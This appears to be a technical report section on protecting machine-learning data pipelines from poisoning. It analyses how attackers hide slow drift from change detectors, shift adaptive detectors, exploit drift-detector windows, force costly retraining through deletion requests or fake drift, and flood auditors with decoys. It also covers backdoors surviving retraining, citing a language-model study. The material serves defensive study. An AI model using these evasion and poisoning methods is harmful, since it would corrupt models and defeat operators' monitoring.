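For a fixed drift, the time to detection grows only with the logarithm of γ. But an attacker who makes the drift proportional to 1/√γ can stay hidden for a time proportional to γ. If damage is drift multiplied by time, this choice does the most damage, and the total is proportional to √γ. When γ = 10,000, a drift of 1 goes undetected for about 15 units of time and does about 15 units of damage, while a drift of 0.033 goes undetected for about 2,300 units of time and does about 77 units of damage. A defender who quadruples γ to get a quarter as many false alarms therefore doubles the damage this attacker can do.

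These formulas describe a signal that the defender watches continuously. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), the same researchers, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, prove that an attacker can also stay hidden for a time proportional to γ when data arrive in separate rounds. Their proof covers normally and exponentially distributed observations.

### Detectors that learn from the data they accept

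So far, the definition of clean data has stayed fixed. But honest data change over time, so many defenders update their detectors with recently accepted data. An attacker can exploit this by sending batches that the detector barely accepts, each of which shifts the definition of clean data slightly in the direction the attacker wants.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this attack on a simple detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector calculates the centre of its n training points and accepts any new point within a circle of radius r around that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a particular target point outside the circle. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point where the line from the centre to the target crosses the edge of the circle. Each poisoned point then moves the centre and the circle r/n towards the target.

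The attack's speed depends on which data the defender keeps. If the defender keeps n points and replaces an old one with each new one, i poisoned points move the centre by i/n radii. If the defender keeps everything, each new point counts for less, and the centre moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by five radii takes 5,000 points in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. Keeping everything is safer, but the detector then adapts just as slowly to honest changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point most similar to the new one, to preserve variety in the training data. The attack still progressed linearly, and it was faster in data with many dimensions.

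These results assume that all new data come from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, honest points pull the centre back towards its starting place. When the centre has moved by D radii, an attacker's point pushes it forward by 1/n and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when

ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, the expected movement never exceeds about 0.05 radii for an attacker who controls 5% of the data, 0.25 radii for one who controls 20%, and one radius for one who controls half.

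As the circle moves, it may start to exclude honest points, which would increase the attacker's effective share. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a trigger that restores a safe copy of the detector and suspends updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

which is only slightly higher when α is small. With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, it rises from 0.053 to 0.058.

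They tested the theory on real web traffic and 20 types of attack on web servers. An attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, simulated poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The minimum shares are low because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the circle, so a detector that separates attacks more clearly would be harder to poison.

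The bound depends on how well the defender can limit ν. In the worked example, where one batch in 100 is poisoned, the centre could move by only 0.01 radii. An attacker who opened enough accounts to send a fifth of all batches could move it 25 times as far. The defender could give each contributor one vote in the update instead of one per batch, but this helps only if accounts are hard to obtain. The proof also assumes that honest data stay centred on the original point. If those data shift, the defender can't easily tell the shift from poisoning.

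### Changes that drift detectors cannot see

Defenders often run a drift detector, a program that compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm if their distributions differ. An attacker might cause false drift to force a retraining, but one who wants to stay hidden needs to change the data without raising the alarm. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, identify the changes that such detectors miss because of the time windows they compare.

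A common detector design compares two adjacent windows of equal length, which both move forward with time. It misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. If the windows are a week long and a contributor sends poison every Monday, each window contains one poisoned Monday, and the two look the same. A defender may have sensibly chosen weekly windows because honest data differ at weekends. The detector still has a chance to detect the attack when it begins, while the earlier window contains no poison.

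| Earlier data in the comparison | Changes that escape detection |
|---|---|
| A moving window next to the recent one | Patterns that repeat with the window's length |
| A fixed window from the start | Patterns that repeat with the recent window's length and have the same average as the fixed window |
| All data up to the recent window | Changes during the initial period, followed by a constant level equal to that period's average |

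The last two designs leave a poisoner few options if the initial data are clean. A poisoned period can't have the same average as a clean one, so with enough data the detector would find any lasting attack. It would also raise an alarm whenever honest data changed permanently. Some detectors compare data only after a whole block has arrived, so an attacker can hide any change inside a block.

Hinder and colleagues also prove that if a defender runs several detectors, an attack has to evade all of them. With daily data, a pattern that repeats every 7 days and every 10 days must be the same every day, so using windows of both lengths leaves no repeating pattern to exploit.

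In experiments with artificial data, a repeating pattern evaded the matching moving-window detector in nearly all of 500 runs, but a detector with a fixed window of a different length detected it easily. The theory assumes unlimited data, and the researchers warn that the attacks might be numerically unstable. A poisoner who controls only some of the incoming data might struggle to keep the pattern exact.

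### A trigger that never relaxes

Repetition can also help the defender, because the attacker risks losing gains in future rounds. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who trims each round's data by discarding the most extreme values. The attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round. Heavy trimming removes more poison but also more honest data. The table illustrates the game with invented payoffs.

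| | Attacker sends mild poison | Attacker sends harsh poison |
|---|---|---|
| Collector trims lightly | Collector −3, attacker 2 | Collector −11, attacker 10 |
| Collector trims heavily | Collector −6, attacker 0 | Collector −6, attacker 0 |

In a single round, the attacker would respond to light trimming with harsh poison, so the collector trims heavily and the attacker gains nothing. Both would prefer mild poison and light trimming. In repeated rounds, the collector can offer to trim lightly while the poison stays mild and threaten to trim heavily if it doesn't. The collector then permanently tolerates some poison in order to keep more of the honest data.

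The first rule Fu and colleagues propose is a rigid trigger. The collector trims lightly until one round's data look too bad, then trims heavily from then on. They call this "Tit-for-tat", but game theorists would call it a grim trigger because the punishment never ends. Tit-for-tat normally means copying the other player's last move, which allows forgiveness.

Whether the threat works depends on four quantities:

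- g is the attacker's gain from a round of cheating. Fu and colleagues treat both sides alike and set g to the average of the two sides' gains from cooperation.
- δ is the concession, the gain per round that the collector gives up to leave room for noise. Because of the symmetry, an attacker who complies gets g − δ.
- d is the value of the next round relative to the current one. With d = 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same gain now.
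- p is the probability that a round of cheating passes as compliance.

An attacker who always complies expects (g − δ) + d(g − δ) + d²(g − δ) and so on, which adds up to (g − δ) / (1 − d). An attacker who cheats gets g now but reaches the next round with light trimming only with probability p, so the total is g / (1 − dp). Compliance pays more if

δ < g(d − dp) / (1 − dp).

| Chance that cheating passes, p | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Largest concession δ |
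|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10(g − δ) | 1.2g | 0.88g |
| 0.8 | 10(g − δ) | 3.6g | 0.64g |
| 1 | 10(g − δ) | 10g | 0 |

In the invented game, with d = 0.9, cheating brings the attacker 10 per round and complying brings 2, so g is 10 and δ is 8, or 0.8g. The attacker complies if cheating passes 20% of the time, but cheats if it passes 80% of the time. If cheating always passes, no concession is small enough. Fu and colleagues write that a low p calls for a large concession, but their formula gives an upper limit on δ, which a low p only loosens.

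The attacker also has to care about the future. With d = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the limit falls from 0.64g to 0.17g. The proof assumes that an attacker gets nothing after the trigger goes off, which is false if the attacker can return under another name or still profit from poison mild enough to survive heavy trimming.

### A trigger that relaxes again

A rigid trigger eventually goes off even if the attacker always complies, because the quality of honest data varies. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, the trigger has a 63% chance of going off within 100 rounds. After that, the collector discards good data forever. A larger concession delays this but can't prevent it. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, since the attacker expects to lose the light trimming anyway. If the false-alarm chance were 5% per round, the limit on δ for p = 0.8 would fall from 0.64g to 0.48g.

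Fu and colleagues therefore propose an elastic trigger, which trims more heavily after a bad round and then relaxes. If it trims heavily by mistake, the collector loses a few rounds of good data. The attacker also has a reason to return to mild poison.

The rule they tested doesn't quite do this. Let T be the percentile above which the collector discards values, A the percentile at which the attacker places the poison, and T₀ a base level, such as the 90th percentile. In each round, the collector uses

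new T = T₀ + k × (old A − T₀ − 1),

where k is 0.1 or 0.5. As printed, this formula makes trimming lighter after harsher poison. With k = 0.5, poison at the 99th percentile moves the cut-off to the 94th, and poison at the 87th moves it to the 88th. The cut-off follows the poison instead of punishing it. A defender who wants an elastic trigger should reverse the sign, and test the result against an attacker who is free to choose A.

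The theory behind the elastic trigger comes from physics. According to the principle of least action, a mechanical system follows a path for which small variations don't change a quantity called the action. The action is the sum over time of the Lagrangian, a function of positions and speeds. Fu and colleagues replace positions with the two players' accumulated payoffs, and time with the number of rounds. They represent the elastic trigger as a spring between the two payoffs and conclude that the payoffs will oscillate.

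Their paper assumes as an axiom that the game obeys this principle. The axiom doesn't follow from game theory, in which each player maximises their own payoff and nothing generally makes two opponents jointly optimise a single quantity. The derivation also has a sign error. Their Lagrangian adds the spring term, whereas physics subtracts it, and as written it makes the gap between the payoffs grow exponentially. The rules in their experiments don't oscillate forever either. With k = 0.5, the cut-off settles near the 87th percentile and the poison settles just below it, near the 86th, so the poison survives. The condition on δ uses only ordinary discounting, so it holds without the axiom.

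The experiments weakly support both triggers. In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on a 600-record dataset with an attack ratio of 0.4.

| Defence | Attacker's behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean data | No poison | 96.8% |
| None | Poison at the 99th percentile | 95.5% |
| Fixed cut-off | Poison at random above the 90th percentile | 95.1% |
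| Fixed cut-off | Poison just below the cut-off | 94.9% |
| Rigid trigger | Complies | 96.1% |
| Elastic trigger, k = 0.1 | Follows a set formula | 95.6% |
| Elastic trigger, k = 0.5 | Follows a set formula | 95.7% |

Accuracy with the best trigger was 0.6 percentage points higher than with no defence, a difference of about four records if the test used all 600. The poison did little harm even without a defence, lowering accuracy by only 1.3 points. Each defence also faced a different attacker. The fixed cut-off faced poison placed just below it, while the attackers facing the triggers followed scripts that made them cooperate, so the tests assume the cooperation that the triggers are supposed to produce.

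In tests on grouping similar records, using no defence worked best when poison was rare, because trimming removed mostly honest data. The triggers had a clear advantage over fixed cut-offs only when the attack ratio was between 0.2 and 0.5. Few companies would face that much poison from regular contributors, and a company that did would have more reason to close those contributors' accounts than to bargain over the cut-off.

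## Triggers for retraining and how attackers force them

Early research on spam filters treated retraining as a move in a two-player game. The spammer decides whether to rewrite spam to get past the filter, and the operator sees what arrives and decides whether to retrain. Suppose rewriting costs the spammer $5,000 and retraining costs the operator $20,000. If the spammer rewrites and the operator doesn't retrain, the spammer takes $30,000 from the operator. If the operator does retrain, the spammer takes only $3,000, because some of the rewritten spam arrives before the new filter is ready.

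| | Operator keeps the filter | Operator retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer keeps the old spam | Nothing happens | Operator loses $20,000 |
| Spammer rewrites | Spammer gains $25,000; operator loses $30,000 | Spammer loses $2,000; operator loses $23,000 |

Once the rewritten spam arrives, the operator loses less by retraining than by putting up with it. A spammer who foresees this doesn't rewrite the old spam, so the operator never has to retrain. If retraining cost more than $27,000, the operator would put up with the new spam, so the spammer would attack.

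The result reverses if the attacker wants to hurt the operator and counts all the operator's losses as gains, including the retraining bill. Rewriting then brings the attacker $23,000 − $5,000 = $18,000 because the operator retrains. A defender who automates retraining therefore needs to know how much retraining saves and how little an attacker can spend to trigger it.

### When retraining pays

Suppose it costs the company in the worked example $20,000 to retrain its model. As the data change, the model makes more mistakes, and the daily cost of these mistakes rises by $100 every day. If the company retrains every T days, its average daily cost is

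$20,000 / T + $50 × T.

The best interval is 20 days, at an average cost of $2,000 a day. By the twentieth day, mistakes have cost $20,000 in total, the same as retraining. These two costs are equal at the best interval however fast the model ages, as long as the daily cost of mistakes rises at a steady rate. The company can therefore retrain whenever accumulated losses reach the cost of retraining, without knowing the rate in advance. If the model aged four times as fast, the company would retrain every ten days under this rule, at an average cost of $4,000 a day, compared with $5,000 on a fixed 20-day schedule.

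| Trigger | When the defender retrains | Weakness without an attacker | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | After a fixed time | Ignores how fast the data change | Send poison just before the company collects its training data |
| Measured drift | When recent data differ enough from earlier data | The change may not harm the model | Imitate drift |
| Accumulated error | When estimated losses or errors since the last retraining reach a limit | The estimate may be wrong | Send data that inflate the estimate |

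Without an attacker, triggers that weigh costs seem to work better than triggers that only detect drift. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an old model, given the data and the queries the model must answer. On real datasets, its method retrained less often than drift detectors and was more accurate. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) goes further and forecasts the model's future performance. But both methods judge performance on incoming data, and an attacker who supplies some of that data can distort the estimate.

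A schedule is the only trigger that an attacker can't use to force extra retraining. Defenders can't always rely on one, though, because some events, such as a request to delete someone's data, require a prompt response.

### Certified removal

The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" on request, and regulators have extended such rules to models trained on the data. Retraining without the deleted data satisfies the request but takes a lot of computation. Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to get the same result with less.

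Certified removal (Guo et al., 2020) makes quick approximate updates to a model and retrains it when the updates' total error might be too large. It works for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

1. **Train with noise.** The company finds the weights θ that minimise the model's error plus λ times a penalty on large weights. It also adds a random term whose size depends on a number σ. This noise will hide small errors in later updates.
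2. **Update quickly.** When someone asks for a deletion, the company estimates how the weights would have turned out without that example. The estimate is Δθ = H⁻¹g, where g is the example's pull on the weights and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current solution.
3. **Add to the error bound.** The update isn't exact, so the company keeps a running upper bound β on the error. Each deletion raises it by γ × ‖X‖ × ‖Δθ‖ × ‖XΔθ‖, where X is the remaining data, γ is a constant that depends on the loss function, and the double bars measure size.
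4. **Compare the bound with the trigger value.** If β is above σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the company retrains from scratch and resets β to zero. Otherwise, it keeps the quick update.

ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee. For any set of possible models, the probability that the deletion process produces one of them is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same bound holds with deletion and retraining swapped. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the trigger value is about 2.28.

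This trigger resembles the cumulative-sum test in the previous section, but it deducts no allowance, so even honest deletions set it off eventually. It also responds to a bound on the error, so an attacker can force a retraining by raising the bound, even if the true error stays small.

### The slow-down attack

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed how an attacker can use poisoned data to force retraining. The attacker contributes training examples, waits for the company to train on them, and then asks for their deletion. The poison doesn't have to make the model worse, so an accuracy test won't reveal it.

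The change in weights, Δθ, appears twice in the formula for the bound. If deleting an example moves the weights four times as far, it adds about 16 times as much to the bound. The attacker therefore looks for examples with unusually large influence on the model:

1. Start from ordinary examples and keep their correct labels.
2. Calculate how each feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, affects the cost of deleting the examples.
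3. Change the features in the direction that raises this cost.
4. If the changes exceed a set limit, scale them back to fit within it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times.

Marchant and colleagues measured the retrain interval, the number of deletion requests that the company handles with quick updates before its first full retraining. Their main test used Binary-MNIST, a set of handwritten 3s and 8s, and only 20 poisoned images. They limited the total change to each poisoned image's 784 pixels to the equivalent of turning 39 black pixels white. They assumed that changes this small would go unnoticed in an occasional manual audit, but they didn't test this on people.

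The table shows their results on four datasets, averaged over 100 repetitions. They cite Guo and colleagues' finding that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. With a retrain interval of N, the average cost of a deletion, measured in quick updates, is therefore

(N + 1,000) / (N + 1).

| Dataset | Retrain interval, clean | Retrain interval, poisoned | Average cost, clean | Average cost, poisoned |
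|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 8.5 | 110 |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 15 | 52 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 9.3 | 26 |
| Human activity (sensor readings) | 42.2 | 8.95 | 24 | 101 |

Poison did not change accuracy before the deletions on the three image datasets and lowered it by 0.2 percentage points on the fourth. If a quick update costs the company $20, which matches its $20,000 retraining cost, poison like that in the Binary-MNIST test raises the average cost of a deletion from about $170 to about $2,200.

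The attacker needs little knowledge or computing power. In the tests above, the attacker could see the other users' data. When Marchant and colleagues gave the attacker only similar data, the retrain interval was practically the same, at 7.88 on Binary-MNIST and 19.0 on MNIST, though the attacker still knew the type of model. Preparing the poison took about nine seconds.

The figure of 110 updates somewhat overstates the computation that a long attack causes. Marchant and colleagues also processed 500 poisoned deletions in a row on Binary-MNIST and counted every retraining. Poisoning raised the share of deletions that triggered retraining from 0.656% to 7.69%, or from about three retrainings to 38. The average was about 78 updates per deletion. The attacker had designed the poison for a model trained on clean data, and 500 poisoned examples probably pulled the company's model further from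 that model than 20 did. This much poison also lowered the initial accuracy by 0.8 points.

Honest requests also weaken the attack. If one deletion request in ten were poisoned, the company would retrain about once in 57 requests, and the average deletion would take as much computation as about 19 updates. Even at 110 updates per deletion, certified removal takes only about a ninth as much computation as retraining for every request, so it is still useful, though much less so than without the poison.

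### Evidence from larger models

These results date from 2021–22 and concern linear models with a few hundred inputs. Certified removal doesn't extend easily to large neural networks, because its guarantee relies on a training problem with a single best solution, which neural networks generally lack. The computation also grows quickly with model size. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026), which compares deletion methods, lists it as proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs means eight times the computation. A company could still use certified removal for a linear classifier that takes its inputs from a fixed neural network, and the attack would presumably work there too.

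Nobody seems to have demonstrated the attack on a larger model with certified removal. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) still describes it in terms of the original method. The closest evidence from a neural network comes from *IDSISA* (2026), which splits the training data into ten shards and trains a separate model on each. A deletion normally means retraining one model, but it can spread to others. In an adversarial sequence of eight deletion requests, two required retraining all ten models, and five spread to at least one other model. The test used a small image classifier, and eight requests are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that an attacker can eliminate the compute saved by sharding by choosing the order of deletions, without poisoning any data.

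### Making deletions cheaper to defend

A company can make its model less sensitive to individual examples by raising λ, the penalty on large weights. On Binary-MNIST, a tenfold increase lengthened the retrain interval under attack from about 8 deletions to 512. The average poisoned deletion would then take as much computation as three quick updates instead of 110. But accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.6% without an attack, and to 92.0% with one. Adding more noise also raises the trigger value, but too much noise with too small a penalty made the model so unstable that the first deletion triggered retraining even without poison.

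Screening is less promising. A company could reject examples with large influence on the model, but Marchant and colleagues point out that some clean examples naturally have large influence. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) mentions hash checks, which compare digital fingerprints of the data in a deletion request with those of the training data. These checks block requests to delete examples the company never used, but they don't stop someone who contributed the poison from requesting its deletion.

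**Sharding** limits the cost of each deletion request. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced the best-known version, SISA. As in the experiment above, the company trains a separate model on each shard, and the models vote on every answer. With ten shards, a deletion costs the company at most $2,000. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before each addition. To delete an example, the company retrains from the copy saved before it added that example's slice.

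*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives the maximum saving from S shards with R slices each as a factor of (R + 1) × S / 2. With ten shards of five slices each, the maximum is 30, but only if the deleted example is in the last slice. If each stage of training makes the same number of passes over its data, the average saving is a factor of about 14, and the saving for an example in the first slice is only a factor of 10. The company should assign examples to slices at random so that attackers can't choose to put theirs in the first one.

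At $2,000 per request, ten shards cost the company nearly as much as certified removal under attack. A hundred shards would cut the limit to $200, but each model would train on only 1% of the data. *Machine Unlearning* found that accuracy falls as the number of shards grows, especially on complex tasks. Jasiorski and colleagues lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy with three shards on CIFAR-10, and lost more as they deleted more data. When they instead retrained a single model on the remaining data, its accuracy hardly changed, even after they deleted 30% of the examples.

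**Batching** means collecting requests and handling them together. If B requests fall on shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^B).

For ten shards and 20 requests, this is 8.8. The company would pay about $17,600, compared with $40,000 if it handled the requests one by one. It could also do without shards and retrain the whole model once per batch. But if it retrains after every 50 requests, an attacker can trigger retraining by requesting 50 deletions of harmless data. Retraining once a month instead limits the bill to $20,000 a month, however many requests arrive. People who ask for a deletion then wait about 15 days on average, which may conflict with their legal rights.

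**Fixed-computation deletion** avoids the problem because the amount of work doesn't depend on the data. Some simple models, including linear regression and naive Bayes (a classifier built from counts), can delete an example exactly with a set amount of arithmetic. Some approximate methods for neural networks run for a fixed number of steps. Marchant and colleagues consider these safe from a slow-down, but warn that poison could instead leave some of the deleted data's influence in the model.

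Tavory and colleagues apply the idea to more complex tasks. They train a small base model on a random 0.5% of the data, sort all the data into bins of similar examples, and store the base model's errors in each bin as sums and counts. The finished system corrects the base model's predictions with the bin averages. The company can delete any example outside the 0.5% by subtracting its contribution from its bin's sum and count, and needs a full rebuild only when it deletes one from the 0.5%.

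If a rebuild costs $20,000, the average deletion costs about $100. The attacker can't raise this average by choosing requests carefully as long as the company keeps the 0.5% secret, but can still send many requests. The system can keep several copies, each with its own random 0.5%, so it keeps working while one copy is being rebuilt. With three copies, a batch of B deletions disables all of them with probability (1 − 0.995^B)³. Tavory and colleagues write that it takes more than 1,300 deletions to push this probability above 1%, but their formula gives 49. With 500 deletions, the probability is 77%. Extra copies also increase the total rebuilding work.

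The method came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy, or beat it, on 11 of 15 datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 15.6 points less accurate. These figures are for a version that deletes only an example's label and keeps traces of the example itself. Deleting the label and those traces lowers accuracy further, and a request to erase personal data would usually require both.

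The next table puts these options in terms of the company's costs. The accuracy losses come from different datasets, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Cost of an honest deletion | Cost of a poisoned deletion | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified removal | $170 | $2,200 | None beyond the added noise |
| Same, with ten times the penalty λ | $32 | $59 | About three points of accuracy |
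| Ten shards | $2,000 | $2,000 | Some accuracy, more with each shard |
| Retraining after every 50 requests | $400 | $400 | Delay |
| Subtraction from bins | $100 | $100 | 0 to 16 points of accuracy; keeps traces of the input |

Several of these defences depend on random choices that the attacker doesn't know, but those choices can leak. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA's deletion guarantee can fail when people choose their deletion requests after seeing the models' output. The proof uses models that simply memorise their shards, so their correct answers reveal which examples they hold. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains that SISA divides the data at random only once, so a series of chosen deletions can leave a division that a fresh random draw would hardly ever produce. That division carries information about the deleted data. The proof concerns privacy, but an attacker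 who learned which shard held which example could also spread deletion requests across all the shards. Redrawing the shards at every full retraining would limit how long this knowledge stays useful.

### False drift

Anyone who can send data can set off a drift trigger, without making a deletion request. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe attackers who inject data that imitate a real change. These attackers want the drift detector to react, unlike those in the previous section, who hide their changes from it.

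Many drift detectors give two signals. After a warning, the system stores recent data in a buffer and starts training a new model on it in the background. If the change continues, the detector gives a drift signal and the system replaces the old model with the new one. An attacker who fakes drift therefore forces the defender to retrain and gains influence over the new model. Ten batches from an attacker make up 0.3% of the company's data for a month, but 10% of a buffer that holds one day's data.

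Suppose the company retrains whenever the average anomaly score of a day's 100 batches exceeds 0.3. With clean data, this happens about once in two years. An attacker can use ten accounts to send ten odd-looking batches with an average score of 3, which raises the day's average by 0.3 and sets off the trigger half the time. The accounts cost $50 each, so for $500 the attacker can force a $20,000 retraining about every other day. The batches needn't contain any poison, so an audit would find no reason to close the accounts.

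The company could use the median score instead, since a few extreme batches move it much less than they move the average. With a threshold of 0.375, which gives about the same rate of false alarms, the ten batches would set off the trigger less than 5% of the time. However, the median detects real drift more slowly. If all honest scores rose by 0.3, the median would cross its threshold on about 27% of days, compared with 50% for the average. The attacker could also still set off the trigger by using more accounts.

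The company can also confirm each alarm with data from contributors it has already audited. If these contributors send ten of the 100 batches it receives each day, the company needs ten days of their data to measure a change as precisely as it can with one day of data from all contributors.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that tries to tell real drift from false drift. It uses a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the incoming data, and a rise in reconstruction error suggests drift. They train it to reduce the influence of corrupted examples, and report that it performed well on poisoned streams. But an attacker with enough accounts can send data that look exactly like a real change, and no detector that uses only the data can then tell the two apart.

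A minimum interval between retrainings limits the cost an attacker can add through any kind of forced trigger. In the ageing-model example, the best interval was 20 days, at a cost of $2,000 a day. An attacker who forced a retraining every other day would raise the daily cost to about $10,100. A minimum interval of ten days would cap it at $2,500, a quarter more than without the attack.

This limit costs the company money when honest data changes soon after a retraining. If the data shifted the next day and the resulting mistakes cost $5,000 a day, the company would lose about $45,000 before it could retrain. With certified removal, a minimum interval also forces the company to delay some deletion requests or stop using the model until it can retrain.

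### Poison that prolongs training

Attackers can also make each retraining take more time and computing power. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that waste computing power. Most slow down a finished model, but one (Chen and colleagues, 2023) slows down training itself.

Many developers train until the model reaches a target accuracy or level of confidence. A classifier is confident when it gives one class a much higher probability than the others. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds examples to which a model gives nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The model then needs more passes through the data to learn the complicated features of these examples, so it reaches the target later. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers with two datasets of small images, so its effect on the cost of training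 a large language model is unknown.

A developer can limit the damage by fixing the number of training passes in advance, but training may then stop too early when clean data are hard to learn. Measuring progress on a separate set of trusted data should also help, since the model would no longer have to fit the poisoned examples before training could stop. Removing all low-confidence examples would also remove unusual but genuine ones, which may be the most useful for training.

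### Retraining on data that still contain poison

So far, retraining has been costly but effective. But if the company retrains because it found poison, the new model may be no better than the old one. Audits rarely find all the poisoned examples, and the rest can put the same backdoor into the new model.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, after adding a small white pattern to between 0.2% and 2% of the training images. The pattern made the models misclassify images that contained it. The researchers then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, as if a defender had found them, and retrained from scratch. They measured how often the new model correctly classified images with the pattern, relative to a model trained without poison.

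| Response | Poison healed, on average | Change in accuracy on normal images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18.2% | 0 |
| Full retraining without the discovered poison | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| Earlier method for editing the model | 83.4% | −5.7 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 |

The results of retraining vary widely around the average, depending on how much of the poison the defender has found. When the defender had found only one poisoned image, retraining healed 19.5%, hardly more than doing nothing.

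Potion edits the existing model instead. It weakens the parameters that matter much more for the discovered poison than for the training data as a whole, and strengthens the edit until the model no longer gives most of the discovered images the attacker's label. This can also disable the undiscovered poison, because that poison relies on the same pattern and probably the same parameters. On CIFAR-10, the edit took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

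Schoepf and colleagues also tested the method on larger images, with other patterns and a different type of network, but only on image classifiers. An attacker who planted several unrelated backdoors could keep any that the defender had found no examples of. Editing a model also doesn't guarantee that the data is removed, so it can't replace certified removal or retraining when the law requires deletion.

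A defender may have to find most of the poison before retraining will remove a backdoor. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install one, while 100 failed at every model size. If an attacker has planted 1,000 documents and an audit finds half, the other 500 are still enough to install the backdoor in the new model. The audit would have to find about 900 to leave only 100. A company that discovers poison should therefore use the examples it has found to search for more, such as documents from the same accounts or with the same unusual phrase, and start the full retraining only when that search stops finding them.

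## How flooding exhausts the capacity to verify

Searching for the rest of the poison takes audits, and the company in the worked example can do only six a day. This is enough on a normal day, when the illustrative threshold of 2 flags about three batches. But anyone with an account can raise that number by sending a decoy, a submission made to set off the trigger, whether or not it contains poison. Flooding means sending enough decoys to exceed the verification capacity. The company then has to leave some flagged batches unaudited, and the real poison may be among them.

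Security teams often have too many alerts to check even when nobody is flooding them. According to *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), most alerts in database access audits come from routine work, and auditors can rarely inspect a large proportion of them. Huang and Zhu's *RADAMS* (2021) cites a 2015 estimate that organisations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, equivalent to about ten full-time jobs.

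### The cost ratio

The cost ratio is what a decoy costs the defender divided by what it costs the attacker. Auditing a decoy costs the company $1,000. If an account costs $50 and sends ten decoys, each decoy costs the attacker $5, so the ratio is 200. Attackers who fake drift to force retraining exploit the same kind of imbalance.

A decoy can be harmless because the trigger depends only on the anomaly score. The company learns that the batch contains no poison only after spending $1,000 to audit it. As with false drift, leaving out the poison also protects the account, so the attacker can use it again the next day. Penalties for poisoning therefore don't deter people who send harmless decoys. The company can't punish everyone who sends odd but harmless data either, because honest contributors set off the trigger too.

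Network designers met this problem much earlier. In *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* (1999), Meadows pointed out that strong authentication can help an attacker overload a server. If every message needs a digital signature, the attacker can send messages with false signatures, and the server uses up its computing power checking them. Meadows proposed comparing, at each step of an exchange, the effort the defender has spent with the capability an attacker needs to get that far. By this standard, the company's trigger is badly designed, because anyone who can make a batch look odd can make the company spend $1,000.

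### Twenty decoys a day

Suppose the attacker sends one batch of full-strength poison and 20 decoys a day, all odd enough to cross the threshold. If the trigger flags the poison, about 23 batches need an audit: the poison, the decoys and a little over two clean batches. The company can't tell them apart, so it picks six at random. The chance that it finds the poison is

0.84 × 6/23 = 0.22.

By spending $100 on decoys, the attacker lowers the detection rate from 84% to about 22% and raises the expected damage from about $3,300 to about $16,400. The company also spends about $2,900 more on audits, because its staff now use all six audits every day. Its total daily cost rises by about $16,000, or $160 for every dollar the attacker spends.

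Auditing every alert would cost about $23,000 a day and take nearly four times as many staff. Even if the company had the staff, the audits wouldn't be worth the money, because only about one flagged batch in 27 is now poisoned and a $1,000 audit prevents about $760 of damage on average. By the cost rule for thresholds, once there are 15 or more decoys a day, the company would lose less by not auditing flagged batches. If it stopped auditing them, it would lose $21,000 a day to this attacker, and probably more once others noticed.

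Flooding also gives an attacker reason to use stronger poison. Without decoys, an attacker who knows the threshold chooses a strength of about 1.7, because stronger poison is too likely to lead to an audit. With 20 decoys, a poisoned batch that is flagged still escapes an audit about three times in four.

| Strength m | Expected damage without decoys | Expected damage with 20 decoys |
|---|---|---|
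| 1 | $5,900 | $6,700 |
| 1.7 | $7,400 | $10,700 |
| 2 | $7,000 | $12,200 |
| 2.5 | $5,400 | $14,300 |
| 3 | $3,300 | $16,400 |

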